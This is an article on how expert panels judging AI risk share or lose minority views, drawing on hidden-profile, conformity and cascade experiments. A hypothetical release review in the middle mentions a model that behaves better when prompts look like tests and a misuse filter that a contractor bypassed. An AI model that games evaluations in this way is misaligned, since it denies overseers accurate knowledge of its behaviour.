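# How expert panels on AI risk handle lone dissenters and unshared information

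## What lone dissent and unshared information are, and which panels judge AI risk

An expert panel is a group of specialists who give a joint judgment on a question that none of them could settle alone. Governments and companies have long used panels to assess drugs, investigate accidents and summarise climate science, and they now use them for artificial intelligence (AI) too. Some AI panels estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, some write scientific assessments for governments, and some advise a company on whether a new model is safe enough to release.

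Panels are useful because their members know different things and weigh the same things differently. A panel can lose these benefits if one member's fact or worry never reaches the others, or if they hear it and set it aside. Psychologists have studied these failures in the laboratory for decades, and historians and official investigators have looked for them in accidents and intelligence errors. Panels on AI risk are much newer, and most of the evidence on how they handle dissent comes from their published rules and results.

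### The terms

The distinction between shared and unshared information comes from the psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. **Shared information** is a fact that every member of a group knows before the discussion starts, and **unshared information** is a fact that only one member knows at that point. Suppose four friends are choosing a restaurant. All four know that the Italian place is cheap, so that fact is shared. Only one knows that its kitchen closes at eight, so that fact is unshared, and it still counts as unshared after the friend mentions it. Stasser and Titus acknowledged that some facts are known to several members but not all, and left those cases aside.

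A **hidden profile** is a decision task in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, and combining the unshared facts shows which option is right. The following example adapts a numerical case from Stasser and Titus. Three sisters are choosing between two flats for their mother. Flat A has seven good points and flat B has four, all equally important. All three sisters know the four points for B and one of the points for A. The other six points for A are split among them, two each. Each sister therefore knows three points for A and four for B, so she prefers B. They will quickly agree on B if they only compare preferences, but if they pool what they know, they will find that A wins by seven points to four.

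Everyone in that story agrees, so a vote would be unanimous and a chair looking for signs of trouble would see none. "Right" here means only that the group's combined facts favour the option. Stasser and Titus used this definition of the best option, and they warned that it might still be incorrect because those facts might be incomplete.

A **lone dissenter** is the one panel member whose judgment clearly differs from everyone else's, such as the juror who votes to acquit when the other eleven vote to convict. The dissenter may be more or less alarmed than the rest, and may be right or wrong. A person can dissent without private knowledge, as the juror did after all twelve heard the same testimony. People with private knowledge can also agree, as the three sisters did even though each knew two things that the others did not. Dissent and private knowledge overlap when someone disagrees because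 of a fact that nobody else has. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues tested a related idea in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*. They had groups of three choose among candidates for a professorship, and expected a group to make better use of its unshared facts when one member's first preference differed from the others'.

### Where a minority judgment disappears

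Sometimes nobody mentions the unshared fact. The person who holds it may think it trivial, assume that the others know it, or not be free to mention it. As Stasser and Titus pointed out, a fact that ten people know is also more likely to come up than a fact that one person knows, because any of the ten might remember it. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, note that groups can do well without sharing everything, and that harm is likely when there is a hidden profile. If the unshared fact about the restaurant is that the bread is good, the friends lose nothing by not hearing it.

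Sometimes the member speaks and the others discount the argument. It is harder to tell whether this is a failure, because a panel should discount weak arguments, and an observer has to know how much weight this one deserved. That looks easy in hindsight, which is one reason to be careful with stories about dissenters who were ignored and later proved right.

Sometimes a panel debates a dissenting view properly but then publishes a summary that gives readers no sign of it. If nine forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 1% and a tenth puts it at 40%, the median is 1%, the same as if all ten had agreed. A sentence such as "experts broadly agree that the risk is low" hides the dissent in the same way.

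Different kinds of evidence cover the three points. Hidden-profile experiments mostly concern facts that nobody voices. Experiments with a single dissenter usually begin with an objection that has been voiced and measure how the others respond. Formulas for combining experts' probabilities into one, and the drafting rules of scientific assessments, concern the summary. Accident inquiries can cover any of the three points, but they probably focus more on warnings that somebody voiced, because unspoken worries leave few written records. A remedy at one point may also do nothing at another. For example, anonymous written rounds can shield a junior member from pressure and still end in a single average that hides the member's dissent.

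### The panels

*Scientific assessments* are long reports in which a large group of authors synthesises research for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. Over 100 experts guided the report, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a separate body of 40 scientists and other experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Both reports are intended for policymakers but do not prescribe policy. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Because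 both reports are mostly prose, they record a minority view only if the text states it.

*Forecasting and elicitation panels* produce numerical estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Other researchers use the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous judgments over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds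 in late 2025. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that nobody adds new safeguards.

Much of the large gap between those two results comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues count a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is more than 800 million deaths at today's population. Officials use such numbers to decide which risks to work on first, and other panels use them too. Bengio and colleagues, for example, included forecasts that they had developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

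*Review boards* are groups inside or attached to an organisation that judge whether a particular system is safe enough to develop or release, and make a recommendation to whoever decides. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the review board is a team of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its recommendations range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject this advice, and a committee of the board of directors oversees their decisions. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an assessment of AI companies by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, calls for OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override. Because of this power, a review board whose members all agree can still end up in the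 position of a lone dissenter.

### Why catastrophic AI scenarios are hard for panels

Panels judging AI risk have few past cases to count. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, but these do not contain a catastrophe on the scale forecasters have in mind, and nobody has a reliable way to extrapolate from small accidents to enormous ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. This makes dissenters hard to grade, whereas a panel of weather forecasters can check an eccentric colleague against thousands of past forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* makes clear that it is still an open question whether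 people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically different views about existential risk, so even an excellent record is little help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

Bengio and colleagues note that developers leave undisclosed much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal tests. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). This can hurt a panel in two ways. A company employee on the panel may know something but not be allowed to say it, so it remains unshared information however skilfully the panel is chaired. Or nobody on the panel may know it, in which case there is no hidden profile to solve, and even a flawless discussion can only produce the best judgment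 on an incomplete set of facts.

Experts also disagree widely, and especially sharply over loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some find human extinction by this route plausible and others find it implausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the split to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Experts disagree about less extreme outcomes too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in experts' forecasts about AI into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, and found that each made up roughly half.

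Because opinion is this spread out, whether someone is a lone dissenter depends heavily on who else is on the panel. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% would be alone among nine sceptics but unremarkable among researchers who entered the field because they worried about catastrophe. A sceptic could likewise be alone among those researchers.

Whether a panel should act on a warning also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is correct, *L* the loss from ignoring a correct warning, and *C* the loss from acting on a false one. Acting is better on average when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a missed warning is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so it would be better to act on the warnings of a dissenter who is wrong 98 times out of 100.

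That is a real argument for listening to improbable warnings, but it assumes that acting on a correct warning prevents the whole loss, which is optimistic. It also requires a value for *C*, and false alarms can do substantial harm. They can keep a useful system from people who would benefit, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Finally, the argument requires an honest estimate of *p*, which is what the panel is arguing about.

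### When the dissenter is wrong

Most lone dissenters may be mistaken. Suppose ten panel members independently answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. If nine answer yes and one answers no, the no offsets one yes and leaves eight, so the odds in favour of yes are (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880 to 1. A panel that overrules the dissenter in this case is working as it should.

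This calculation assumes that the nine formed their views independently. If they all relied on the same few papers, their votes together count for little more than one. In the extreme case they count as exactly one vote, which cancels the dissenter's and leaves even odds. So the weight of a majority depends on how much of its agreement comes from shared information. It is hard to tell how independent the members of the AI panels are, but they read much of the same literature, and several people besides Bengio have contributed to both of the international assessments. If a dissenter brings a fact that the other members can check, they can examine it instead of relying on the vote count.

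Giving every dissenter a veto would lead panels to block too many safe systems. Suppose that each member of a review board wrongly objects to one safe system in ten, again independently. On a board of ten, at least one member will object to a given safe system about 65% of the time. On a board of forty, the chance is over 98%. The larger board would block nearly everything, and people would learn almost nothing from its objections about which systems are dangerous. A panel also couldn't consistently defer to every dissenter, since one member may think the group far too alarmed while another thinks it far too calm.

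## Experiments on groups that fail to share what only one member knows

Those calculations assume that somebody voices the objection. Often nobody does, because the one person who knows the fact behind it doesn't share it. Psychologists have reproduced this failure in the laboratory since the 1980s, mostly with tasks called hidden profiles. They still disagree about what causes it, and a chair who addresses the wrong cause gains little.

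### A release decision, fact by fact

Suppose five reviewers are advising a company on whether to release an AI model. All five know three facts in favour of release: the model passed the standard misuse tests, an earlier version ran for six months without a serious incident, and outside testers spent a week on it and found no serious weakness. Each reviewer also knows one fact against release that the others don't. One knows that some of the test questions leaked into the training data. Another has seen the model behave better when a prompt looks like a test. A third knows that the monitoring software misses conversations in several languages, a fourth that a contractor got round the misuse filter in an afternoon, and a fifth that the company has never practised withdrawing a model quickly.

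Each of the five reviewers sees the same three facts for release and a different fact against it. If all eight facts carry equal weight, every reviewer favours release, even though the full set is five to three against it.

Whether the reviewers find this out depends on what they mention. Stasser and Titus described the advantage of widely known facts in their biased sampling model, which Lightle and colleagues later wrote as a formula for groups of four. More generally, suppose *n* members know a fact and each mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. They all stay silent about it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so it comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.3, a fact that all five reviewers know comes up 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows.

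On average, the reviewers will then mention about 2.5 facts for release and 1.5 against. A reviewer starts with three facts for release and one against, and can see that the case against release is stronger only if at least three of the four colleagues mention the facts that only they hold. With *p* at 0.3, the chance of this is 8%.

| Chance that a member mentions a fact he or she knows | Chance that a shared fact comes up | Chance that an unshared fact comes up | Chance that a given reviewer ends up knowing more facts against release than for it |
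| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 83% | 30% | 8% |
| 60% | 99% | 60% | 48% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 90% | 95% |

In this example, a reviewer whose colleagues mention 60% of what they know misses the answer about half the time, even though nobody is timid or prejudiced. Adding members doesn't make an unshared fact more likely to come up. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a panel of ten mentions a fact they all know 97% of the time and a fact only one of them knows 30% of the time. If a second member also knows that fact, its chance of coming up rises to 51%.

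The model also covers members' bias towards facts that support their own preferences. Members reinforce this bias by expecting one another to argue for the option they favour. All five reviewers start out in favour of release, so *p* would probably be lower for the facts against it.

### The student caucuses

Stasser and Titus tested the model on 228 psychology students. Groups of four acted as a political caucus and chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and all three had four bad points. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each student. A therefore looked poor to each student, although together the group knew all eight of his good points. The experimenters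 warned the students that other members might have different information, and collected the profiles before the discussion.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups whose members had read different sheets, 18% did.

Discussion also moved students further from the right answer. In the groups whose sheets all favoured B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. In the groups with split facts, students remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, even though most had already read those points on their own sheets. They had spent much of the discussion reminding one another of what they already knew.

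Members' starting preferences predicted the outcome very well. In 25 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, three members began with one favourite and the fourth with another, and the fourth member's candidate never won. That count includes fully informed groups, whose majorities were usually right, so it shows how closely groups followed their initial majority, not how much doing so harmed their decisions. But the seven groups that correctly chose A when the facts were split among their members all began with at least two members who preferred him.

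Discussing unshared facts seems to improve group decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### The common knowledge effect

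Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, had groups of three read short descriptions of students and judge their grades, first individually and then by consensus. The more members who knew a piece of information beforehand, the more it influenced the group's judgment, a pattern called the common knowledge effect. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) point out in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* that Gigone and Hastie also found that groups failed to use unshared information even when they had mentioned enough of it.

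Gigone and Hastie's explanation for the effect is that members use the discussion mainly to negotiate between the opinions they arrived with. For example, if three people settle on the average of their first estimates, and anyone who knows about a student's missed classes marks that student down by six points, the group's estimate falls by six points when all three know and by two when only one does. A panel that averages its members' written forecasts without discussion gives an unshared fact the same reduced weight.

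### Seeing every fact and still choosing wrongly

Sharing every fact may not be enough for a panel to choose well. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested this with individuals instead of groups. Participants read partial information about job candidates and formed a preference. They then read the record of an invented discussion in which the members mentioned every fact but reached no decision. Most of the participants whose first information had been misleading still missed the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better in quality than facts that contradicted it, and this bias accounted for much of their failure to change their minds.

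Faulmüller and colleagues replaced the invented discussion with plain lists, in case the discussion itself had confused people. Sixteen students read one misleading list, chose a candidate, and then received two more lists with the remaining facts. Four of them (25%) then chose correctly. Another 18 students received all three lists at once and made no early choice, and 14 of them (78%) chose correctly. When 15 real groups of three discussed the same problem face to face, one group found the answer.

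This stubbornness has a fairly innocent explanation. People check a new fact more carefully when it clashes with what they believe than when it agrees, and careful checking turns up weaknesses. They can therefore sincerely conclude that the evidence on the other side is shoddy.

These results can be used to estimate how well a group could do if its members shared everything. Suppose each member of a trio has a 25% chance of being right after seeing all the facts. If the trio goes with the majority, at least two members must be right, which has a probability of 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 16%. If one correct member could always persuade the other two, the trio would fail only when all three were wrong, so it would succeed 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the time. Even a group that shared every fact and always recognised a good argument would therefore fail in about four cases out of ten.

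The 25% comes from only 16 people, so these figures are rough. The comparison also has a flaw that Faulmüller and colleagues acknowledge. The experimenters had labelled the first list as the student's own information, and people tend to overvalue information they think of as theirs.

Another possibility is that people trust shared facts because colleagues confirm them. Faulmüller and colleagues tested this with a version of the invented discussion in which the participant initially preferred candidate C, but the other two members kept confirming facts that favoured candidate B. Afterwards 58% of participants stayed with C and only 19% moved to B, so in this experiment people's first impressions mattered more than their colleagues' confirmation.

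### Faulty memory

Lightle and colleagues suggested a much less psychological explanation. They suspected that students in earlier experiments had valued the candidates' attributes differently, so they paid participants according to the attributes of the candidate their group chose. Each member earned a dollar for every good attribute, lost fifty cents for every bad one, and got nothing for neutral ones. Groups of four held elections modelled on those of Stasser and Titus. They picked the best candidate in 2 of 18 elections without their notes, and in 12 of 12 when they could keep their notes during the discussion.

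The sampling formula shows how much the groups would have had to remember to choose the best candidate. In one of these elections, the best candidate had eight good attributes that were unshared and four bad ones that were shared. The rival had four good attributes that were shared and four bad ones that were unshared. Let *p* now be the chance that a student remembers a fact, and *s* = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ the chance that at least one of the four remembers a shared fact. On average, the group will remember 8*p* − 2*s* dollars' worth of the best candidate and 4*s* − 2*p* dollars' worth of the rival. The best candidate comes out ahead when 10*p* exceeds 6*s*, which requires *p* above about 0.58. The students remembered only 33% of what they had read, so even if they had shared everything they remembered without bias, they would usually have chosen the wrong candidate.

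Lightle and colleagues then shortened the task to seven attributes per candidate. Students now remembered 85% of their facts correctly, which should have led groups to choose the right candidate 78% of the time. Groups did so in 14 of 40 elections (35%). The students weren't withholding facts, since 60% of the groups' checklists were full, and 93% of groups chose the candidate who came out best, or tied for best, on their own checklist.

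The lists contained errors because students misremembered about 13% of their facts, for example by turning a good attribute into a bad one. Groups corrected 124 of 141 mistakes about shared facts, but nobody could catch a mistake about an unshared fact because only one member had seen it. In a hidden profile the shared facts favour the wrong option, so correcting mistakes about them strengthens the case for that option. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had corrected mistakes about unshared facts at the same rate. Students also tended to forget unfavourable facts about the option they preferred, but that accounted for at most five or six percentage points.

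This seriously challenges the usual lesson drawn from hidden profiles, that groups discuss things badly. One objection is that panel members can usually bring documents to a meeting. Lightle and colleagues reply that forgetting in the laboratory stands in for people's limited ability to process and express what they know. That seems right for someone summarising a 200-page test report from memory, but less convincing if they could circulate the report. If the report is confidential, their colleagues, like Lightle's students, have no way to check what they are told.

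Fixed prices probably explain much of why Lightle's groups with notes succeeded every time, while most of Faulmüller's students failed even with full information. A student who has been told that an attribute is worth exactly one dollar cannot decide that it is unimportant. Lightle's students also had a checklist naming all 16 attributes, so they could see which gaps to fill. Reviewers of an AI model have no agreed value for a leaked test question, which makes them more like Faulmüller's students. They also have no complete list of the facts that somebody in the room might know, which leaves them worse off than either set of students.

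### Keeping quiet on purpose

All these experiments assume that members want the group to get the answer right. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero (2004) objected that people in real groups have their own goals, which affect what they mention and how they present it. A reviewer might leave out an awkward result because it would delay a friend's project, or save it for a meeting where it will have more influence. Notes or a better memory would not help in such cases, because the reviewer is withholding the result on purpose.

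Some evidence fits this view. Research that Faulmüller and colleagues cite found that people who were competing were more reluctant to give up their first preferences than people who were cooperating. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined the results of 72 studies in *Information Sharing and Team Performance* and found that groups whose members cooperate more also share more information. The correlation was 0.57 across 14 studies, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It may be somewhat inflated, since several studies measured cooperation by asking members how willingly their group had shared information.

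Hidden-profile experiments with students can't show how often people deliberately withhold information. The students have no career at stake, will probably never need one another's goodwill, and usually have every reason to reveal the information that only they were given. If anything, this makes the results more worrying for real panels, since groups did badly even when nobody had anything to gain from silence.

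### Results across many studies

Each of these experiments is small, so their pooled results are more dependable. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering 3,189 groups and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than fully informed groups. Results vary a good deal between experiments, as the 7%, 18% and 35% success rates above suggest, but groups facing a hidden profile consistently did worse.

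Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch looked at a broader set of studies, covering 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.50 when researchers measured the sharing of previously unshared facts in particular, and 0.32 when they measured general openness in conversation. The link looks weaker for objective outcomes such as profit or a score in a simulation, with a correlation of 0.21 across eight studies, compared with 0.51 across four studies that relied on people's evaluations of performance.

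They also measured how far groups favour shared facts in discussion. The correlation was 0.62 in tasks with a demonstrably right answer and 0.86 in tasks that called for judgment. The second figure comes from only four studies, but it is more relevant to panels on AI risk, because their members can rarely prove to each other that an estimate is correct.

Reimer and colleagues (2010) also combined many experiments and found a smaller bias towards shared facts than expected. These findings conflict less than they might seem to. A group will mention shared facts more often because more people know them, as in the release example (83% versus 30%). A conversation dominated by shared facts is therefore weak evidence that members look down on unshared ones, although it can still lead them to the wrong decision.

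In Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's analysis, group members shared more information when they were similar to one another, and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. Organisations put specialists from different fields on a panel because each knows things the others don't, but such groups tend to share less.

### Whether professionals do better

Students choosing between imaginary candidates have little in common with a safety panel. For a closer comparison, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, recruited 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, paid professionals who make group decisions as part of their work. In groups of three, they chose the best of three candidates for a management post, using criteria from their own profession. Eight other board members who saw the complete profiles had all picked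 the same candidate, so the right answer was clear enough to people with all the facts.

Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a unanimous decision found that candidate, or 19%, which is almost exactly the students' rate in 1985. The number of members who favoured the best candidate at the outset made a large difference:

| Members who first preferred the best candidate | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
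| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 0 |
| One | 16 | 2 |
| Two | 7 | 5 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

A lone member who was right from the start persuaded the group in two of 16 cases. The sample is small, but the result casts doubt on the hope that experienced people will recognise the better argument when one colleague makes it.

The board members didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 5.0 for confidence in the decision and 5.5 for satisfaction with the process, and neither rating was related to whether the group had chosen correctly. Groups that spent less time talking were more confident. So a panel's sense that it had a good discussion is poor evidence that it did, at least on a task like this one.

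Experience in making decisions clearly didn't protect these professionals, but the experiment didn't test how groups handle facts that members know from their own work. Each participant's unshared facts came from a randomly assigned sheet, which they had ten minutes to memorise, and nobody told them that their colleagues had different sheets. A security specialist on a real panel knows her facts from years of work, can explain why they matter, and has colleagues who expect her to know things that they don't. That should make her facts more likely to come up and harder to dismiss. It might also lead her to assume that some of them are too obvious to mention.

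These experiments also cannot show how often real panels face a hidden profile, because the researchers create one on purpose. Hidden profiles are probably more common in safety reviews than in most decisions, because the main test results usually go into a summary that every reviewer reads, while a doubt about how a test was run may be known only to the person who ran it.

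## Experiments on what one dissenter does to a group

The person who ran the test may decide to mention her doubt, and then hear every colleague call the system safe. Psychologists have studied this kind of situation since the 1950s. Some studied how a united group affects a lone dissenter, and others studied how the dissenter affects the group.

### Pressure on the dissenter

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, sat a male student in a room with six to eight others and showed them two cards, one with a single line and one with three. Each student in turn said aloud which of the three lines matched the single line. The wrong lines differed in length by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. But all the other students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the subject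 spoke.

The 123 real subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never did, and a few did almost every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists describe human nature, argues that retellings of this famous conformity experiment usually leave out that people resisted more often than they gave in.

The pressure levelled off once the majority reached three. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and the rate stayed at roughly a third for majorities of up to fifteen. If panels work the same way, a lone dissenter faces about as much pressure on a panel of four as on a panel of sixteen.

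When one other person gave the right answers, subjects' errors fell to a quarter of their usual rate. Errors fell to 9% even when Asch planted a dissenter who chose a line worse than the majority's. When a partner who had been answering correctly went over to the majority after six rounds, subjects gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, their errors rose less than when he joined the majority.

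Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated Asch's result with 210 students at the University of Bern, each of whom sat in a group with five confederates. About half of the students earned nothing extra for accuracy and gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. The rest earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer and were wrong 25% of the time.

They also had the confederates agree on answers to five political questions. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects said so too, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Because this gap compares groups pushing in opposite directions, the effect of either group was probably about half as large, though nobody answered alone for comparison. Even so, these results are more relevant to AI risk panels than the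 line judgments are, because panelists, like subjects answering political questions, can't measure the right answer on the spot.

In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader review, Baron and colleagues paid people for accuracy in identifying and describing figures they had seen. Payment reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The finding is shaky because there were only 90 participants, but it makes sense, since someone who badly wants to be right about a hard question has good reason to take other people's answers seriously.

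### Going along and changing one's mind

Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, and those who had given in described different experiences. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some suspected that the others were blindly following the first speaker or were victims of an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide it. All of them underestimated how often they had yielded. Some of those who held out had come to believe that the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw.

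Psychologists distinguish private acceptance, in which someone who yields to a group changes her mind, from public compliance, in which she goes along but keeps her doubt. A secret ballot might reveal a panel member's doubt if she merely complied, but not if she changed her mind, because she would no longer have that doubt.

In an experiment from the 1950s that Franzen and Mader describe, Crutchfield asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of those answering alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of those who believed that the others agreed, even though their answers were anonymous. So hiding people's names doesn't remove the group's influence. In Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018), only 8% of subjects changed their minds on a local political issue after reading information against their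 view, but 38% did so after discussing it in a group for 30 to 45 minutes. The experiment had 58 subjects, and it can't show whether arguments or social pressure changed their minds, because the discussion involved both.

### Information cascades

A dissenting view can also disappear when nobody feels any pressure. Suppose reviewers are judging whether an AI system is safe, and it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer privately runs one test that gives the right answer two times in three. They announce their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. Every reviewer wants to be right and goes with her own test if the evidence is evenly balanced.

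| Reviewer | Own test | What the earlier verdicts reveal | Odds of safe to unsafe | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Safe | Nothing | 2 to 1 | Safe |
| Second | Safe | One "safe" test | 4 to 1 | Safe |
| Third | Unsafe | Two "safe" tests | 2 to 1 | Safe |
| Fourth | Unsafe | Two "safe" tests | 2 to 1 | Safe |

Each "safe" test doubles the odds that the system is safe, and each "unsafe" test halves them. The third reviewer knows of two "safe" tests and her own "unsafe" one, so she still thinks the system is twice as likely to be safe as unsafe, and she says "safe." She would have said "safe" whatever her test showed, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her verdict, and he and everyone after him are in the same position she was. Economists call this an information cascade. A panel of forty could unanimously approve the system because of two "safe" tests, even if the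 other 38 reviewers' tests all came back "unsafe."

If the system is in fact unsafe, the first two tests both mislead with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or one time in nine. The overall risk is higher because, when the first two verdicts conflict, they cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh. This repeats with each pair of reviewers until a pair agrees, and that pair is wrong one time in five. A panel of nine that speaks in turn will therefore reach the wrong majority verdict about 20% of the time. If the nine counted their test results instead, they would be wrong about 14% of the time. Adding members pushes the error rate from counting towards zero but leaves the error rate from speaking in turn at about 20%.

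The third reviewer sincerely thinks the system is probably safe, so she hasn't given in to anyone, and a secret ballot afterwards would not change her verdict. But she also thinks there is a one in three chance that it isn't safe, and her verdict doesn't show that. If each reviewer announced a probability of danger instead of a verdict, the first three would say 33%, 20% and 33%, and the fourth could work out from the rise that the third had seen something worrying.

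Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the idea with two urns. Each participant privately saw a draw from an urn that the experimenters had picked, predicted aloud which urn it was, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early predictions made it rational to follow them. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result and also found substantial cascades when participants were rewarded for conforming. An expert who wants colleagues to think her judgment is sound is in a somewhat similar position.

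People don't follow one another as readily as the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and found that the average player abandons her own evidence only when the odds against it are better than 2 to 1. The third reviewer faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so a typical person in her position could go either way. A reply in the *Jena Economic Research Papers*, *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2012), objects that Weizsäcker estimated quantities the players already knew, and that his test could find mistakes where there were none. If people are this stubborn, they lose money but help everyone who speaks later, because a verdict that follows the speaker's own evidence gives the others new information.

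### What the minority does to the majority

The psychologist Serge Moscovici thought his colleagues had paid too much attention to conformity. According to the handbook chapter *Minority Influence*, he saw minorities as the root of social change and believed that they influence people differently from majorities. In an experiment by Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), groups of six named the colour of 36 blue slides. Two members of each group were confederates who called every slide green. The four real participants said "green" 8.42% of the time, or about three slides each. When the confederates wavered, calling 24 slides green and 12 blue, the figure was 1.25%.

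That is much weaker than the effect of Asch's majorities, and it took two people who never wavered. Moscovici argued that the more important effect is hidden. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) asked people to report the colour of a slide and then the colour of its afterimage, the complementary colour people see on a white screen after looking at a coloured one. The reported afterimages shifted when the confederate supposedly spoke for a minority, and shifted more once the confederate was absent. It would be remarkable if a stranger's odd opinion could change what people see, and other laboratories have had mixed results repeating the experiment.

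The more modest claim that minorities influence people more in private than in public has better support. In 1994 Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 experiments on minority influence and found that the effects were strongest when people answered privately and the questions were only indirectly related to what the minority had argued. The effects were weaker on what people said publicly. A panel might therefore outvote a dissenter who still changes how some members think about a related question a month later.

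Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self-definition, defensive processing, and influence*, note that researchers often define the minority in these experiments as people with no special competence or status. A security specialist who objects to a release has competence and status, so the experiments may understate her influence.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth gave a different reason to value dissenters. She argued that a minority view, even a wrong one, leads people to examine all the options, including ones that neither side has proposed. In her experiment with Joel Wachtler, people looked for a simple shape hidden in complicated drawings. Those who had heard a majority's answers tended to copy them, while those who had heard a minority's answers tended to find correct ones that nobody had mentioned. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in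 Hidden Profile Situations* that such experiments often expose people to dissent individually, for example on a sheet of paper, and that a group arguing face to face may behave differently.

### Dissent and hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help their student caucuses. They gave some groups sheets that all favoured the same wrong candidate, and others sheets that split the members two against two between the wrong candidates. The split groups did no better, with 12% choosing the right candidate compared with 24% of the others. One likely reason is that the sheets often failed to produce the intended disagreement. Members' preferences matched the plan in about a quarter of the groups at most.

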